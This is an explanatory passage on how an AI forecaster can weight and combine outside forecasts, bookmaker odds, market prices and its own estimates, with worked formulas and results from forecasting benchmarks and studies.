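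Bates and Granger were forecasting quantities. For yes-or-no questions, an AI can't simply put Brier scores into their formula, because much of a Brier score comes from chance rather than the source's mistakes. Scores of 0.16 and 0.17 would give weights of 52% and 48%. But if a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.15 on the same questions, the sources' own errors are 0.01 and 0.02, and the weights should be 67% and 33%. Nobody knows the perfect forecaster's score, so it is safer to use the weight that would have given the best combined score on past questions.

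### Why fitted weights often lose to equal weights

Researchers have repeatedly found that a plain average does at least as well as carefully fitted weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Wang and colleagues report, for example, that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data in a competition with 100,000 data series.

The usual explanation is that the gain from ideal weights is small and the cost of estimating them is larger. Take two sources with independent errors and variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the better source is 60%, which gives a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% more. For any other weight w, the variance is

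0.6 + 2.5(w − 0.6)².

A fitted weight therefore beats equal weights only if it falls between 50% and 70%. With 20 past forecasts from each source, the fitted weight would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so equal weights would do better on average. With 100, the typical error would fall to about 5 points, and the fitted weight would do better. The two methods would perform equally well at roughly 23 forecasts. That number would be far higher for yes-or-no questions, because each outcome provides much less information about a source's error.

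*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the puzzle is due less to the weights than to errors in the forecasts themselves, which vary so much that they can hide large differences between weighting schemes. On this account, many studies could not have detected any benefit from better weights. Sources also change, so weights that fitted an earlier period may not suit the next.

Both explanations support equal weights for sources of similar quality, but neither is a reason to include a bad source. If two sources have independent errors, averaging them equally is better than using the better source alone only when the worse source's error variance is less than three times the better source's. For example, the flu markets should get no weight when the FluSight ensemble is available, and other golf bookmakers should get almost none when Pinnacle's closing odds are. An AI should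 drop clearly inferior sources and average the rest.

An AI forecaster should also calculate the average of the forecasts instead of choosing a number after reading them. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read ten forecasts and write a final one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, because it gave outliers too much weight. A version that searched for facts to settle the disagreements did better, at 0.1125. The reasons given in the forecasts can therefore be useful for finding errors, even if a model is bad at weighing them.

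### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s for weighting experts who have no record of settled forecasts. The organisers ask each expert to give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for quantities in the expert's field whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

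The calibration score is a p-value: the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit those percentages at least as badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores together determine the expert's weight. The usual method multiplies them, and it can give zero weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

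The calibration score penalizes misses heavily. Suppose two experts answer 20 questions and have equal information scores. The first expert has two true values below the 5th percentile and two above the 95th, with the rest split evenly between the middle ranges, and gets a calibration score of about 0.62. The second has four below and four above, with the rest again split evenly, and scores about 0.006. Because of four more misses, the second expert gets about a hundredth of the first one's weight.

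Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. But this comparison set and tested the weights on the same questions, which favours performance weights. A fair test would use the quantities the studies set out to forecast, but their true values seldom become known, so researchers set the weights on some of the test questions and score them on the others. In one such check, *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, about invasive fish in Lake Erie, the performance-weighted forecasts got somewhat worse on new questions but still beat equally weighted ones.

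Cooke's results probably differ from the economists' because his experts vary so much in accuracy. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third were statistically accurate, so identifying them could help a lot. Cooke has promoted the method for decades, and a wider set of independent tests on new questions would strengthen the case. An AI can't give bookmakers test questions, but it can weight the members of a panel by their performance on settled questions that all of them have answered. It should use far more than 20 questions, or limit how unequal the weights can become.

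### Incentives and track records

A source's incentives suggest which way its forecasts are biased. Suppose a trade association publishes the chances that its members' building projects will finish on time. It has a reason to overstate them, so before any results are in, an AI might subtract 5 percentage points. As results come in, the AI should rely less on this guess and more on the association's record:

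correction = [n/(n + k)] × record + [k/(n + k)] × prior guess.

Here n is the number of settled questions, and the record is the percentage of projects that finished on time minus the average forecast. The constant k is the number of questions at which the record and the guess get equal weight. It equals the variance of a single outcome divided by the variance of the AI's estimate of the bias. An outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), or about 0.2 for forecasts around 70%. If the AI's guess of 5 points could easily be wrong by another 5, k is 0.2/0.05², or 80.

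| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Settled questions (n) | 20 | 720 |
| Weight on the record | 20% | 90% |
| Record | +10 points | +3 points |
| Prior guess | −5 points | −5 points |
| Correction to the next forecast | −2 points | +2.2 points |

After 20 questions, the record has a standard error of 10 points, so projects could have beaten the forecasts by 10 points through luck. The AI should still lower the next forecast slightly, because the association has a strong incentive to exaggerate. After 720 questions, the standard error is under 2 points, and the AI should raise the forecast despite that incentive.

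The same formula can pull fitted weights towards equal weights when data are scarce. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler used a formula of this kind in 1986 to estimate how forecasters' errors vary and overlap, according to Wang and colleagues.

The settled questions have to resemble the new one, and n should count independent events rather than separate contracts on the same election. A long record can also lose its value if incentives change, for instance when a market grows large enough to be worth manipulating.

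Incentives that make individual forecasts worse sometimes improve their average. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis of contests in which only the winner gets a prize. The best strategy in such contests is to exaggerate private information and play down what everybody knows. This makes the entries more varied, and more of their errors cancel out when the forecasts are averaged. A forecaster too bold to be a good anchor alone may therefore still be useful in a large panel.

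### When agreement means little

If N sources have the same error variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has a variance of

v × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

Averaging two sources with the same error variance halves that variance if their errors are independent, but cuts it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding more sources with the same correlation hardly helps, because the variance of the average can never fall below 80% of a single source's variance.

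Dividing v by this variance gives the number of independent sources that would be equally accurate:

| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose five retail bookmakers put a team's chance of winning at 60% because they all follow the same sharp bookmaker, and an independent statistical model puts it at 40%. A plain average of the six probabilities is 57%, but an AI that first merges the five bookmakers into one source gets 50%.

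Past errors are the best evidence of copying. If two sources tend to make similar errors on the same questions, the AI should put them in one group, average within the group, and then combine the groups. If it has no record of past errors, it can check whether one source's price regularly moves just after another's, or whether several news articles quote the same poll.

### When to push the average away from 50%

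Forecasters often extremize an average, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain why this can help. First, random errors pull an average of high probabilities down, because someone who should say 98% can be 20 points too low but only 2 points too high. The median avoids this problem, and averaging log odds arguably does too. Second, each forecaster stays cautious because they know they lack some information. The group as a whole has more information than any one member, so every kind of average tends to be too cautious.

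The usual way to extremize is to multiply the average log odds by a factor above 1, like a recalibration slope. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a one-parameter version on forecasts by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used alternatives. However, the forecasts covered only 69 events, all geopolitical, which is little evidence for how far to extremize on other subjects. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the similar concern that a freely chosen factor gives researchers too much room to fit past data.

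Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that works reasonably well whatever the overlap between the sources. Their result assumes that extra information has diminishing returns. They move the average p̄ away from the base rate p₀:

p = p̄ + (d − 1)(p̄ − p₀).

Extremizing multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by a factor d. The best d is 1.29 for two sources and rises towards 1.73 as the number of sources grows. If the base rate is 30% and two sources average 50%, the extremized probability is about 56%. For two sources, a plain average is guaranteed to achieve at least 71% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with both sources' information could achieve. Extremizing raises this guarantee to 76%.

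The base rate is a better reference point than 50% for adjusting a combined forecast. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30%, each has found a reason to expect more rain than usual, and combining their evidence gives 62%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 would wrongly lower it to 22%.

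Extremizing makes the forecast worse when the sources share their information. Suppose ten analysts all say 70% after reading the same polls, and 70% is right. Doubling the log odds would raise the forecast to 84% and worsen the expected Brier score by 0.02. In the model by Lichtendahl and colleagues, N equally good sources get a combined weight of N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ is now the correlation between their information. This is the same expression as in the table above, so with a correlation of 0.8 even ten sources justify a factor of only about 1.2. In some cases, shared information means the AI should move the average back towards the base rate.

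Good Judgment Project volunteers often had different information, and extremizing (moving a probability closer to 0 or 1) improved their combined forecasts. Bookmakers and traders can see each other's prices, so a combination of those prices needs much less extremizing. An AI that has already applied a recalibration slope to a source should avoid correcting the same underconfidence twice.

### A worked example

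An AI has to estimate the chance that the governing party's candidate will win a two-candidate election in three weeks. It takes 50% as the base rate and has three sources.

A retail bookmaker offers 1.50 on the candidate and 2.60 on the opponent. The raw probabilities are 66.7% and 38.5%, and the overround is 5.1 points. Subtracting half of the overround from the candidate's raw probability gives 64.1%. The AI has no measured slope for bookmakers' election odds, so it makes no further correction.

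On Kalshi, the best bid is 68 cents and the best offer 72, so the midpoint is 70%. The AI applies the cautious slope of 1.34 from Le's check on Kalshi's political prices, which gives 75.7%.

A university survey of political scientists, now two weeks old, averages 62%. Respondents with reputations to protect tend to be cautious, so the AI's prior guess for the slope is 1.2. The panel's 20 settled questions suggest a slope of 1.7. With k = 80, the AI uses a slope of 0.2 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.30, which raises the 62% to 65.4%.

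The AI then estimates each source's error variance in log odds. It assigns 0.10 each to the bookmaker and the market, and 0.27 to the survey (0.20 plus 0.07 for its age). Because the bookmaker probably watches the market, the AI assumes their errors have a correlation of 0.8 and averages the two into one group, which has a variance of 0.09. Weighting by inverse variance gives the group 75% and the survey 25%.

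| | Bookmaker | Market | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the slope | 64.1% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Slope | 1 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Corrected probability | 64.1% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| Log odds | 0.580 | 1.135 | 0.636 |
| Weight | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

The weighted average of the log odds is 0.802, which is a probability of 69.0%. The AI doesn't extremize this result because all three sources rely heavily on the same polls and it has already moved two of the sources' probabilities away from 50%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.11 would have given 70.9%.

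Equal weights for the three sources would have given 68.6%, almost the same answer. Leaving out the market's slope would have given 66.7%. The AI should therefore check whether that slope applies to this contract before it refines the weights.

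## How far an AI should depart from its anchor

The estimate of 69.0% in the election example came entirely from outside sources. If an AI that has read the polls and the local news puts the probability at 80%, it has to decide how far to move from 69% towards its own estimate. In the largest test so far, most AI systems would have done at least as well by copying the market price.

### What AI systems do with a price

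In ForecastBench's main competition, forecasters see the ten-day-old freeze value of each market question. The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index,

100 × (1 − √Brier score),

which gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to one who always says 50%. The next table shows results on market questions that Dominus compiled in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
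| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.93 |
| Copying the newer price, from the day forecasts were due | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Best system from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Adding the price raised their index by nearly 17 points, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored even higher.

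Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. 442 scored significantly worse, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, needed because a few of 527 forecasters will beat the price by luck. The comparison is a little harsh because forecasters had seen only an older price, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also failed to beat that older price.

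Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so it is fair to test them without the correction for multiple comparisons. Tested that way, both beat it, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

Each of these index values applies only to one date and one set of questions. Copying the newer price would have scored 76.31 in April 2026 but 72.26 by August, because the later questions were harder. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same months, although their forecasts had not changed since July 2024. On the 200 market questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the market price scored 81.5. An index of 78 would have beaten the price in August but not on those 200 questions.

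The Forecasting Research Institute used the same leaderboard to support its July 2026 claim that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system had just become the first AI to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. The institute tested whether the two were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Because the test compared the AI with superforecasters, it leaves open whether the AI adds any information to the market price.

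Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the leading systems might be copying the prices they were given. It cited GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Copying makes ForecastBench a poor measure of a model's own skill, but it is a sensible way to forecast for a model with nothing to add, and most entries would have done better if they had copied more.

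### A test of skill beyond the anchor

Subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's does not show who added information beyond the price. If everyone answers the same questions, every score falls by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) illustrates this with the July 2024 round of ForecastBench. The best of 130 AI entries, a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100, worse than the price alone at 0.069.

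A better test is whether the AI's forecasts improve a prediction that already uses the price. Write x for the log odds of the price, z for the log odds of the AI's forecast, and P for the fitted probability. The test fits two equations to settled questions:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + bx

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + bx + cz

The measure of skill is how much higher the log probability of the actual outcome is, on average, under the second equation than under the first. An AI that copies the price gains nothing, because z contains the same information as x. An AI that is less accurate than the market can still gain if it uses information that traders lack.

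The second equation always fits the past at least as well, even if the AI's forecasts are noise. With N questions, luck produces an average gain of about 1/(2N), which the test subtracts. Across 25 rounds up to May 2026, this correction cut the AI models' average gain from 0.0046 to 0.0012. A gain of 0.0012 means the AI's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters' gain was 0.091, or nearly 10%.

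The superforecasters' figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round. On those questions, their advantage over the models had a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so it was probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The models were also at a disadvantage because they answered fixed prompts and did no research of their own. A model that cannot search for recent news is unlikely to know something that traders have missed. Systems from outside teams, several of which searched the web, averaged 0.0040, but this falls to about zero without their best round.

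Developers can run this test on their own AI if they record its forecast, the price at the same moment and the eventual outcome. The test works for a whole system over many questions, but it is too noisy to rank individual models on a few hundred.

### What a weight on the AI's forecast means

Suppose the market gives a probability g and the AI, on its own, gives f. Their linear pool can be written as

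q = g + λ(f − g),

where λ is the weight on the AI. If the price is 70%, the AI says 55% and λ is one third, the combined forecast is 65%. The weight is not the chance that the AI is right. It is the share of an average disagreement that the AI should keep.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the weight that gives the lowest Brier score. Rearranged, their result is

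λ = ½ − (B_AI − B_market)/(2A),

where B_AI and B_market are the two Brier scores and A is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The combination beats the market by λ²A. If the AI and the market are equally accurate, each gets half the weight. A less accurate AI still deserves some weight as long as its Brier score exceeds the market's by less than A.

Alur and colleagues estimated such weights for Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster in 2025. On 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets, the AI scored 0.126, the market 0.111 and the combination 0.106. The best weight on the AI was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 47%. By the formula above, the AI and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. The questions covered 322 contracts at five dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

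On 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. The best weight on the AI when combined with the market was 87%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The AI's 0.075 matches the score of a version that had the market price in its prompt, while a version without the price scored 0.085. If the 87% was calculated for the version with the price, it overstates the AI's independent skill, because a forecast that already uses the price gains little from having it added again.

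Neither weight will apply unchanged to a newer model. Suppose a newer system scores only 0.005 worse than the market, compared with 0.015 for the AIA Forecaster. If its forecasts still typically differ from the market's by 21 points, its weight rises to 44%. But a better system's forecasts may also be closer to the market's. If the typical difference shrinks to 10 points, the weight is 25%, lower than for the older, less accurate system.

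The weight an AI's own forecast deserves also depends on the market. Tiwari and colleagues combined four AI models with outside forecasts on 4,974 questions. The models had no access to the market price or a search tool, and the best of them had a Brier score 25% higher than the outside forecasts. The combination still beat the outside forecasts by about 3%. The models' total weight fell from 20% in the quarter of markets and forecasting crowds with the fewest participants to 3% in the quarter with the most. These were small or old models, so a current system with good search probably deserves more weight. The decline with participation is more likely to hold for current systems, because a busy market's forecast already reflects more of the available information.

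Small improvements take many questions to confirm. When the weight is near its best value, a combination that beats the market's Brier score B by an amount G needs about

n = 16B/G

independent questions before the improvement reaches two standard errors. The AIA Forecaster's improvement of 0.005 needs roughly 400. On Polymarket questions, Tiwari and colleagues found an improvement of only 0.0004, which would need about 2,500, and they had 1,904. An AI with a shorter record should borrow a weight from a similar system and move gradually towards its own.

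### Putting the price in the prompt

The simplest way to use a price is to include it in the AI's instructions, and the wording matters. Kalshi offers contracts on whether a company will say a particular word in its next earnings call. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used 856 of these contracts in *Forecasting Future Language*. They gave GPT-5.1 recent news and the transcript of the company's previous call, then tried several ways of adding the price from a week before the upcoming call.

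| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without the price | 0.1991 |
| GPT-5.1 with the price as one more piece of text | 0.1674 |
| GPT-5.1 with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% the updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to start from the price removed three quarters of the gap left when the price was just another piece of text. The model still moved too far from it, and only the mixture beat the market. Confirming the mixture's advantage of 0.001 would take more than 2,000 independent contracts, so it could easily be luck.

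The model's updates helped mainly when the market was unsure. When the model and the market were on opposite sides of 50%, the model scored better in 22 of the 38 cases where the market price was between 50% and 70%, but in only one of the 14 where it was above 70%.

The search agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also received the market price as an anchor. It beat the price by 2.3 index points on market questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was 0.1 points behind the price on one set of 100 questions and 5.1 points ahead on another set from two weeks later. A developer who saw only one of these sets could have concluded either that the agent was no better than the price or that it was well ahead, depending on the set.

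Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi contracts, gives models market prices and trading volumes alongside news articles. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events, about three quarters in sport. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. In a separate test on 100 events, models given the price but no news did almost as well as models given both. Adding news mainly made their accuracy more consistent.

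Matching the market's accuracy was not enough to make money betting on it. Betting $1 on whichever side of each contract was underpriced according to GPT-5's forecast returned about 94 cents per dollar, and no model broke even.

The models in Prophet Arena also gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely gave a probability near 100% even when traders were almost certain. Alur and colleagues found the same bias in their own system and corrected it with a recalibration slope of 1.73, which improved its score on ForecastBench from 0.114 to 0.108. That slope would turn 80% into 92%, removing an apparent 12-point disagreement with a market price of 92%. An AI should therefore correct this bias in its own forecasts before it treats a gap from the market as a disagreement about the event.

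### Withholding the price until the AI has answered

Developers can also hide the price from the AI, record its independent forecast and then combine that forecast with the price. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) withheld the price from ten leading models of late 2025 and early 2026. The models forecast 150 Kalshi contracts at five points between opening and closing. The next table gives skill scores for three of the models, all with web search. The score is 1 − B_AI/B_market, so a positive number means the AI beat the price.

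| Market price | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.05 |
| 10 to 20 points from 50% | +0.07 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| 20 to 40 points from 50% | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.37 |
| More than 40 points from 50% | −0.69 | −1.07 | −0.83 |

Timing mattered as well. Claude's Brier score was 17% better than the market's just after trading opened and 83% worse just before it closed.

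Part of the pattern in the table comes from the skill score itself. If the market correctly prices an event at 50%, a forecast that is 7 points off has an expected Brier score 2% higher than the market's. At 97%, the same error makes it 17% higher, because the market's own expected score is much lower. But the models were also usually less accurate than the market when they disagreed strongly with an extreme price. When Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points, it did better than the market in 81% of cases where the price was near 50%, but in only 20% of cases where the price was below 10% or above 90%.

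Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and some of these cases are the same contract at different dates. They also ran the searches after the contracts had settled, relying on date filters, which let later information through in the ForecastGym tests. Such leaks may have made the models look more accurate than they were. Still, Dominus also found across ForecastBench that AI has most to add when the market is unsure, so studies with three different designs agree on this pattern.

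Showing an AI the price makes its own answer more accurate but less useful as a second opinion. The improvement in the AIA Forecaster's scores from 0.085 to 0.075 suggests the gain in accuracy. To measure the loss, Tiwari and colleagues looked at how much combining a model's forecast with an outside forecast could improve on the outside forecast alone. The possible improvement in Brier score fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072 when the model had seen the outside forecast first.

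An AI can get both benefits by recording its own estimate before it looks at the price and then combining the two with a formula. The recorded estimates also provide the data to test whether the AI has skill beyond the anchor.

### Training on prices in place of outcomes

Market prices can also shape an AI's forecasts through training. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. The reward depended on how close a model's forecast came to the current price, measured by cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two are equal. The cross-entropy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 1.66 to 0.42, below the 0.62 of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

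Training on outcomes failed in the same project, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. An experiment with school arithmetic shows why outcomes are hard to learn from. Levy chose problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a model for coming close to the correct answer. Another treated a correct answer of 40 as a 40% probability, drew 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for coming close to the draw. The model trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems right, and the one trained on random draws got about 65%. A model that received no feedback on its answers got about 67%, so the random feedback did not help with only 512 examples.

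These results show that a model can quickly learn to imitate prices. Levy scored both the model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet against prices, so the results don't show that the model forecasts events better. In an October 2026 note, Levy adds that a feature of the training method has since been found to harm calibration, which weakens the case against training on outcomes. A sensible compromise is to train on prices first, when data are scarce, and on outcomes afterwards, so the model can learn where prices are wrong.

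### When to defer and when to depart

The main argument for deferring to a market price is that it may already reflect what the AI has found. Suppose the price is 70% and the AI finds an article with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the event. If traders have not seen the article, the probability is 82%. If they have, it is still 70%, and moving to 82% would count the article twice. If the AI thinks the two cases are equally likely, its forecast should be 76%, halfway between them.

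In a busy market, an AI can usually tell whether the price already reflects an article by comparing the article's date with that of the last trade. But information that takes work to assemble, such as a count from hundreds of court records, may be missing from the price even if every record is public.

*ForesightFlow* (2026) recounts a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that prices cannot be perfectly informative if information is costly to acquire. If prices were perfectly informative, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. The argument shows that there must be errors in prices, but it doesn't help an AI find them.

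The results on participation suggest that an AI should give its own forecast more weight when the market is thin. When prices have a known bias, as Kalshi's political prices do, the AI should correct the price rather than give its own forecast more weight, which would also add its own errors on every question where the bias does no harm.

An AI can check a departure from its anchor by converting it into a likelihood ratio. Moving from 97% to 90%, for example, requires evidence that is 3.6 times as likely if the event will not happen as if it will. An AI that cannot point to such evidence should stay at 97%.

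For an AI with good search tools but no track record, one third is a reasonable upper limit on the weight given to its own estimate when the market price is well away from 0% and 100% and the contract is not heavily traded. In the election example, that weight would move the forecast from 69% to about 73%. If the contract is heavily traded or the price is close to 0% or 100%, a weight of a tenth or less is safer, which would put the forecast at about 70%. These limits don't apply to new evidence that traders cannot have seen, and the AI should apply the full likelihood ratio for that evidence.

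### When the other traders are AIs

AI systems now trade in the markets that other AI systems consult. At a prediction-market conference in June 2026, one founder told the writer Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said that his company's AI had beaten both Kalshi and Polymarket (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). These cases show that a single AI system can have enough money to affect prices in a small market. They do not show what a typical AI trader earns, because founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

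If AI traders find real information, market prices become more accurate and other AIs have more reason to defer to them. Alur and colleagues note that widely available AI forecasters could make later predictions in markets harder for the same reason. The weight that an AI was right to give its own forecast in 2025 may then be too high, even if the AI has not changed.

The danger is that many systems share the same mistake. Levy describes a question on whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by a certain date. An AI search service wrongly reported that it had broken down, and the model that read the summary gave a probability of 100%, while the market stood at 0.6%. If many traders had relied on the same service, the market price would have been wrong too, and would have seemed to confirm the model's answer.

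A simple calculation shows how the error builds up. Suppose AI traders have moved the price a fraction s of the way from where other traders would have set it towards the AI's view. An AI with the same view then gives itself a weight of λ. The total weight on that view is

s + λ(1 − s).

If other traders would have set the price at 60%, the AIs' own estimate is 80%, and that estimate has a weight of s = 0.6 in the price, the price will be 72%. An AI that gives its own estimate a weight of one third and the price two thirds then answers about 75%. The actual weight of its estimate in that answer is 73%, because the price already includes the AIs' estimate.

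Copying causes a different problem. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system matched the market on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system wrote in its explanations that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, so its agreement was no evidence that the market was right. If such systems also trade, they add money to a market without adding information. By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, this copying leaves a larger reward for anyone who still does original research.

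An AI can watch for both problems by comparing its own errors with the market's, using forecasts it made before seeing the price. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the correlation between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. If that correlation rises from year to year, agreement between the AI and the price is weaker evidence, whether the cause is AI traders or models that reason more like human traders. The AI should then use recent questions to re-estimate how to weight its own forecast against the price, and look for a source that does not depend on the same models or search service.
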